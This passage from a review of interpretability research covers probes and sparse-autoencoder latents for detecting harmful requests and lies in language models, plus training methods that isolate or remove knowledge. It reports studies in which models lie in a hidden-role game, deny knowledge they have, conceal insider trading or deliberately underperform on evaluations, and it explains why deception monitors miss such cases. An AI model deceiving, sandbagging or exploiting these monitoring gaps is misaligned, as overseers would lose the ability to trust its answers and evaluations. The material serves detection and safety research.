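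The question-mark problem may explain the different results. If most malicious training examples were questions and most harmless ones were instructions, the classifier could learn that questions are malicious. HarmBench's instructions would then look harmless. Smith and colleagues had cleaned up the formatting, trained on HarmBench itself, and included harmless requests that contained harmful text. Their new data were also closer in form to their training data. The disagreement between the two studies is more about what a classifier learns from a particular set of examples than about what the activations contain.

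Wang and colleagues tested the effect of format by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious request with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations, using Alpaca and AdvBench, was 99.5% accurate on the original requests but classified only 20.6% of the cleaned ones as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded the cleaned requests, the probe classified 96.0% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process". On familiar data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, with accuracies of 84% to 100%.

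When asked whether requests were safe, three of the models classified at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench as harmful and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly as harmless. The information needed to separate harmful from harmless requests must therefore be available somewhere in their computation. These questions did not cover the cleaned requests, so we don't know whether the models would have classified the bread recipe as harmless. The detector built on the harmfulness direction did better on XSTest but also missed many harmful messages from unfamiliar sources.

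### How well labels fit safety latents

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to catalogue 1,758 safety latents from five layers of Qwen2.5 3B. The latents relate to pornography, politics, violence and terror.

To find candidate latents, they had a language model rewrite risky queries to remove the concept while keeping as much of the wording as possible. They kept latents that were active on many of the original queries but few of the rewritten ones. A language model then labelled each latent.

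To score a label, they divided new text into segments and asked a language model to predict, from the label alone, which segments would activate the latent. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the latent's actual activity. For example, if a latent is active on the first, third and fourth of four segments, but the model predicts only the first and third, the score is 0.58.

The average scores were much lower than this:

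| Model that wrote the labels | Average correlation | Labels above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 71.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 43.1% |

Weng and colleagues count a latent as interpretable if its label has a correlation score above 0.2, and they note that their scores are comparable to those in earlier work. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in a latent's activity, and one of 0.33 for only about 11%. Scores also depend heavily on which model writes the labels, so a low score may reflect a poor label rather than an uninterpretable latent.

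The number of safety latents also depends on the autoencoder's settings. At one location in layer 17, an autoencoder with 20 active latents per token had 366 safety latents with an average label score of 0.37. With 200 active latents per token, there were 1,160, but their average score was only 0.29. With 2,000, there were none. The number of safety latents is therefore a poor measure of how many safety concepts the model has.

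Most of these labels also name subjects, such as the web addresses of adult sites, rather than harm. Removing violence from a query usually changes its topic as well as removing any harm. A latent could therefore pass the filter and still activate on the question about how Julius Caesar died.

### Probes for deception

People can judge whether a request is harmful by reading it, but to judge whether a statement is a lie, they need to know what the model believes. Researchers commonly define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and take its belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie, so the same sentence can be a lie in one conversation and honest in another.

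As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect the intention to deceive. They paired each factual statement with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest. The model's response, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", was the same in both cases. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe would respond to the instruction's effect rather than the statement's truth. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on evaluations, but the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

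Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets and found an average AUROC of 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 when the model's task was to lie convincingly in a game, but only 0.518 when the model deliberately underperformed. It scored 0.374, worse than guessing, when pressure in the prompt led the model to contradict facts it knew. The choice of model may partly explain these results.

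The researchers also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the scores, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The best single pair of instructions raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset would have raised it to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because they chose the pairs after seeing the test results.

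Probes trained on each dataset separately scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations usually seem to contain enough information to detect a given kind of deception, but no single direction seems to work for all kinds. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) removed deception directions one after another and kept finding more, from 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to nearly 100 in larger ones. With so many directions available, a probe's training examples largely determine which one it learns.

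A probe can also learn the wrong concept from its training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three models. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. A probe could recognise the false answers from the prompt alone, so the researchers also made a version with both answers placed after the character's prompt.

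In a separate test, the false answer was the one that followed the instructions. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high value means the probe rated true answers as more truthful than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | False answer obeys the instruction |
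|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same statements, plus prompts that demand false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two rows are probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The low values in the last column suggest that these older probes had partly learned to detect disobedience, which usually accompanies dishonesty in their training data. The new probe in the last row was trained on examples where one occurs without the other. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since the researchers designed its training data for that purpose. Its scores with the character prompts are stronger evidence.

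There are probably more such confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two others, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The researchers count a false answer as a lie even when a user has asked the model to play the character, whereas Natarajan and colleagues think developers would rather ignore harmless role-play. A probe can't satisfy both definitions, so collecting more data won't settle which one to use.

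Testing a lie detector on new topics is not enough to show that it generalizes if everything else stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history, but all the examples used the same template, and the probe may have learned that instead. A better test keeps the words of the answer identical and changes only whether it is a lie.

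In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on part of Liars' Bench, a large collection of honest and dishonest responses. In this part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown that it knows it. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. The researchers then compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers, all consisting of the sentence "I do not know the answer." In Llama's middle layer, directions computed from deceptive and honest characters were no better than random directions at telling these lies from the honest answers.

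The researchers then built a direction based on whether the model knew the answer, instead of whether it was being deceptive. They put the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. When the researchers set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the best of six detectors caught only 47% of the lies. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, fewer than 5% of the answers that detector flagged would be lies.

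### Latents labelled "deception"

An alternative is to search an autoencoder's labels for "deception". DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game that a player wins by hiding its role. They gave 38 models a transcript that ended with the other players asking which side the model was on. Every model lied at least once, although some played only a few times.

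In autoencoders for Gemma, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Of the latents the researchers checked, only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. They also turned more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B up or down, but the model kept lying. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when they applied it to a latent for bananas.

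One likely reason is that text about deception differs from deceptive text. A latent labelled using stories of betrayal and articles on misinformation may respond to those subjects, which are absent from a lie such as "I am a Snail". The experiments are small and preliminary, but they are a good reason not to treat an inactive "deception" latent as evidence of honesty.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. On 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of latent activity separated refusals from responses in which the model made the trade. But the most distinctive latents had labels like "financial trading transactions" and "securities market regulation", so the pattern may reflect trading rather than dishonesty.

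*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) is more encouraging, since it identifies several latents that change consistently when a prompt tells the model to lie. These could help detect lies, but they might also respond to the instruction itself. They would need testing in a setting like the Secret Agenda game, where nobody tells the model to lie. It may also help to search for latents by their effects on behaviour, as researchers did for the toxic persona latent, and label them afterwards.

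### Hazards that a model represents but misses

A detector's success on new data does not show whether the model uses the information it detects. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to test this in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen2.5 7B, including 144 that doctors had judged to involve a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's written answers identified 65 of the hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

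The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards by steering. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of medical concepts that people can switch on or off.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise 20 hazard latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
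| Qwen: add the direction from missed to detected hazards | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard latents had no effect, even though 3,695 latents in the autoencoder were significantly associated with hazards. Qwen may still use its hazard information, because changing random latents had no effect either. The intervention may have been too weak, or later layers may have compensated for it. The autoencoder was also poorly suited to this purpose. The researchers trained it only on the 400 cases, and on average 1,455 of its 16,384 latents were active on each token, which is far from sparse.

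The last intervention did change Qwen's behaviour. It used a direction computed from the difference between hazards Qwen had detected and hazards it had missed. This direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the one that separates hazardous from harmless cases, so it may partly represent a readiness to recommend urgent care rather than the presence of a hazard. The refusal and harmfulness directions differ in a similar way. The study therefore gives strong evidence that Qwen's activations contain information about hazards, but weak evidence about how much Qwen uses it.

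The gap between what the model represents and what it writes is probably smaller than the 53 percentage points Basu and colleagues report. They calculated it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which is a different kind of measure. They also measured the detection rate by searching the answers for keywords, and a better search raised it from 45% to 73%.

The probe's score may also be inflated. Doctors wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half came from real patient messages. A detector that only distinguished doctor-written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

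Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. This would work even if the model never used the information the probe detects. But the probe would have to be reliable on real messages, and only 12 of those in the study involved a hazard.

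## Assigning meanings to dimensions during training

Most detectors for harm and deception work on trained models, so researchers have to work out what each direction represents. Researchers can instead choose a meaning first and use labelled data during training to assign it to a particular unit or group of parameters. Objectives without labels can't do this because they don't determine which latent represents which factor.

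### Predictions through named units

In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model for classifying images. One layer of the network has a unit for each concept on a written list, and the final layer makes its prediction from these units alone. Training can reduce two errors together:

loss = prediction error + λ × concept error

The concept error measures how far each unit's value is from the label for its concept, and λ sets how much this error counts in the training loss. The final layer is usually linear, so each unit's contribution to the prediction is its value multiplied by a weight. We can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct a unit that has the wrong value.

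A unit can still carry information beyond what its name describes, which is called leakage. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse a request using only two units, "violent words" and "money". The table gives invented values after training.

| Request | "Violent words": label | "Violent words": unit | "Money": label | "Money": unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I kill my neighbour?" | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
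| "How to kill the lights in my room?" | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| "How can I make some counterfeit money?" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "How do I open a savings account?" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The labels are the same for the first two requests, and also for the last two, so no final layer could decide all four correctly from the labels alone. With the trained values, a final layer can decide all four correctly by refusing whenever the two units add up to more than 0.75. The units now encode harm as well as their own concepts, yet they look perfectly accurate because every value rounds to its label. With cross-entropy as the concept error, a value of 0.6 for a label of 1 gives an error of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, compared with 0.11 for a value of 0.9. If λ is small, the better predictions lower the total loss despite this larger concept error.

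Suppose someone raises the "violent words" unit from 0.6 to 1 for the lights question because it contains "kill". The correction fits the unit's name, but it makes the model refuse a harmless question. Rounding the units before the final layer would stop this leakage, but the model would then need a separate unit for harm.

### Named units in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, adapted the design to language models. To classify reviews, they had ChatGPT list concepts for each class and used a sentence-embedding model to score how closely each text matched each concept. They then set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class from the concept. On Yelp reviews, this correction raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above an ordinary fine-tuned model's 97.8%.

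However, the correction makes the concept labels depend on the sentiment that the model is meant to predict. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, its target is zero for a positive review that complains about the prices. The unit then learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". When Sun and colleagues switched this unit off, the predictions for 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive, and another language model labeled 79% of those reviews as describing something as overpriced. The other 21% may be that model's mistakes, or the unit may also have represented some general negativity.

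Writing text takes far more concepts than anyone can list, so the version that generates text has unnamed units beside the named ones, and the final layer takes both as input. The model could then generate text without using the named units. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover the concept from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier's predictions uniform. They tested whether the named units control the output by setting one to 100 and the others to 0, then checking whether the generated text matched the concept.

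| Dataset | Detection, with / without the classifier | Control, with / without the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.964 / 0.968 | 0.82 / 0.57 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.986 / 0.983 | 0.95 / 0.69 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.944 / 0.942 | 0.85 / 0.52 |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 0.992 / 0.993 | 0.76 / 0.21 |

The named units detected their concepts equally well with and without the extra classifier, but had much less control over the text without it. As with probes, accurate detection did not guarantee that the model relied on the unit.

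Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot from Llama 3 8B with four named units, for harmless queries, harmful queries, harmless responses and toxic responses. It identified toxic queries with an accuracy of 0.9996, and its responses followed the settings of the response units with a score of 0.91. The design uses separate units for the harm in a request and the kind of reply, which researchers had to disentangle after training in ordinary chat models.

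The detection score may not hold on unfamiliar data, because the test set presumably comes from the same two datasets as the training data, and probes with similar scores have failed on unfamiliar data. In one example, the harmful-query unit responds to words like "kill" and "people", so the lights question would be a useful test.

The response units can also make the chatbot write toxic text, so setting them to "harmless" leaves that ability in the model.

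### Why a silent output can hide a feature

Developers might instead train a model until its output for an unwanted feature disappears. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tested what happens to the feature in a small autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four dimensions. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, and several have to share space (superposition). In the clearest case, features A and B point in opposite directions.

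If we leave out the other features, B's output is

ReLU(q(x_B − x_A) + b)

where x_A and x_B are the strengths of the two features, q is a positive weight and b is a constant called the bias. Take q = 1 and b = 0. When B is present at 0.8 and A is absent, the output is 0.8. Lowering b to −1 gives ReLU(−0.2) = 0, so the output vanishes, but the activation still contains B at full strength. Setting b back to 0 restores the output.

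The loss makes this solution attractive because it only measures outputs. Samanta and colleagues added a penalty on the square of B's output to the usual reconstruction error. For a feature of strength t and an output y, the relevant part of the loss is

(y − t)²/16 + y²

which is lowest at y = t/17. Even the ideal solution is therefore a smaller output that ranks inputs exactly as before. In practice, training pushed most of B's outputs to zero.

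Across 100 models with A and B in opposite directions, the silenced output detected B with an AUROC of 0.505, about the same as guessing. Restoring the bias alone raised this to 0.815. Even then, the output detected only 35.5% of the inputs containing B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Deleting B's direction from the activations removes A as well as B. In a comparison of 30 models, this more than doubled the error for A, from 0.020 to 0.046.

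The representation was bound to survive in these tests because Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed. When they trained the encoder at the same rate as the decoder, B's contribution shrank to about 1% of its original size, and restoring the bias no longer helped. A linear probe did no better than chance, but a more flexible probe made of decision trees still detected B with an AUROC of 0.72, down from 0.93. A small amount of noise reduced this to chance, so the remaining signal was weak.

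B also shrank when Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B. B's contribution interfered with those outputs, so removing it made them more accurate. They don't claim that language models follow the same dynamics, but their results are a good reason to test more than the output before calling a feature deleted.

### Giving a subject its own parameters

Deleting knowledge would be easier if the model had stored it in a known place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, arrange this during training. The gradient gives the change in the loss for a small change in each parameter, and ordinary training uses it to update all of them. Gradient routing multiplies it by a mask m that depends on the example. In the simplest version, a parameter θ with gradient g and learning rate η changes as follows:

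θ ← θ − η × m × g

For text about a dangerous subject, m is 1 for the chosen parameters and 0 for all others. After training, developers can set the chosen parameters to zero.

Cloud and colleagues first tried the idea on an autoencoder that encodes each image of a handwritten digit as 32 numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to the first half of the code and 5–9 to the second, with a penalty on large values. A new decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5–9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

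In a language model with 303 million parameters, the word "California" was routed to a single dimension during training. Adding to that dimension's value made the model write about California. After training, the dimension was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which had not been routed. This broader meaning helps catch related text that nobody labelled, but it makes "California" an inaccurate name for the dimension.

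Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen parameters initially harmed the model's predictions on general text even more than on virology text, so they retrained it briefly on general text. They then trained it on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge would return. Compared with before the deletion, the loss was still 0.182 higher on virology text and 0.032 higher on general text, which means the typical probability of the correct next token was about 17% lower on virology and 3% lower on general text. The effect was targeted, but the model kept much of its ability to predict virology text.

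Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Cloud and colleagues had earlier blocked gradients at the activations of a few layers, which disrupts other updates and lets some information through. The new method masks the parameter updates directly in every layer. It also switches off the chosen parameters on some of the ordinary text, so that the model learns to work without them.

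Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each block of the network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. At any level of general performance, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained without the biology articles. It needed about 5% to 6% more training compute than an ordinary model to reach the same general performance.

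Relearning the removed knowledge was also slow. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on biology and counted the steps it took to match a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Steps to regain biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts a finished model's activations on the subject | 50 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 |
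| Biology in its own parameters, then deleted | 350 |

The deleted model had a slightly higher loss on general text, which may partly explain its resistance to relearning. Shilov and colleagues found that, in the later stages, it relearned biology at about the same rate as an undertrained model that had never seen the biology articles.

### Several subjects and missing labels

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each subject a removable module beside a shared core. Their 800-million-parameter model has modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialised code. The four modules allow one model to provide 16 combinations of subjects. For example, a company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

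A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts that subject as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. In a smaller test on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.94 on the core stories and 0.95 on the extra topics it kept. Filtered models, which were trained separately without the unwanted topics, scored 0.96 on both. On one removed topic, the modular model scored 0.61 and the filtered one 0.65. Even a model that has never seen a topic can predict much of its text, because most of the words and grammar are not specific to it.

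The results on the real subjects were also close to those of filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. Between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, larger models scored lower on the removed subjects. Low-rank adapters, which are small add-ons trained separately for each subject, did about as well but interfered with one another when several were active.

These models separate the core from the modules less strictly than the diagram shows. Training on text about one of the special subjects also updated the shared parameters half of the time. Roland and colleagues allow this because it helps the model learn the subject, although it also leaves more knowledge of the subject in the core.

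The advantage over filtering is clearest when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and let unlabelled text update all of the model's parameters. The method's average score on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. A filter leaves unlabelled virology text in the training data, so the model learns from it as usual.

Cloud and colleagues call the likely explanation "absorption". Training on labelled examples first builds useful features in the chosen parameters. These features also activate on similar unlabelled text and reduce the model's error there, which leaves less for other parameters to learn. Shilov and colleagues found support for this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish text mostly updated the parameters reserved for Spanish even without a mask.

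The researchers also measured how much Spanish the model learned outside the parameters reserved for it. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, those other parameters learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 0.7% of that unlabelled text. This percentage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The results may not carry over to other kinds of knowledge, because Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English.

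The same approach can work when most labels for behaviour are missing. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost in a small grid, but the reward distinguished the two squares only in some episodes, and the agent could see which ones. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost in those episodes and to go to a nearby ghost in the others. The researchers instead routed the two behaviours to separate modules and kept only the module for reaching diamonds. With labels in 5% of episodes, this worked about as well as the other methods did with labels in 30%.

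### Separating a request's goal from its framing

Labels can also consist of pairs of inputs that differ in few factors, as in the identifiability results. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, used pairs to separate a request's goal from its framing. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts that changed either the goal or the framing and kept the other fixed.

One method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to turn its activations into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. The loss brings the goal vectors of two prompts closer when the prompts share a goal, and their framing vectors closer when they share a framing. It also discourages overlap between the goal vector and the framing vector. The network must also be able to rebuild the original activation from the two vectors together.

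The detector uses only the framing vector. It learns the usual range from about 1,200 benign prompts and flags anything more unusual than 95% of them. The table compares it with JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations, and lists accuracy followed by the F1 score for the version that chooses the most informative layer.

| Model | JBShield | Framing detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
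| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

The framing detector was more accurate on all eight models, though its F1 score was lower on two of them. In practice, it would still need a second check, because jailbreaks are rare and the detector flags about 5% of ordinary prompts at its threshold.

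The separation is also incomplete. In Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and differences in goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues accept some overlap because removing all of it could discard information that helps detection. The detector may therefore flag some prompts for their goal, even though the vector is named only for framing.

### What the labels leave out

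Training with labels assigns dimensions only to the concepts that someone chose to label. A bottleneck with a unit for toxicity may represent deception in its unnamed units. Probes and autoencoders can search for a concept after training, but Roland and colleagues' modules have to be in place before training starts, and adding another later would require more training.

The labels also depend on someone's definition of harm. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) notes that definitions of toxicity vary, and gives a common one that covers responses rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. A unit that perfectly learned labels based on this definition would still be a poor detector of harm, because it would miss polite instructions for counterfeiting money and might flag an angry but honest editorial.

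Labels for subjects have a similar problem, because the knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a weapon, and a module for virology will contain both. Narrower labels are hard to produce at scale. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering with it would remove over 8% of the training data. With a removable module, developers can at least keep the useful knowledge for users they trust, but they still have to decide who those users are.

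The evidence for removal also comes mostly from the loss on text rather than tests of dangerous abilities, and from models far smaller than those companies now deploy. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation. A user could also supply the missing information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this.

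Some harmful behaviour comes from data that few people would label as dangerous. Training on bad car maintenance advice led GPT-4o to recommend robbing a bank, but a scheme with modules for virology and cybersecurity would have treated that advice as ordinary text. A latent like the toxic persona could then form in the shared parameters, and researchers would have to look for it after training.
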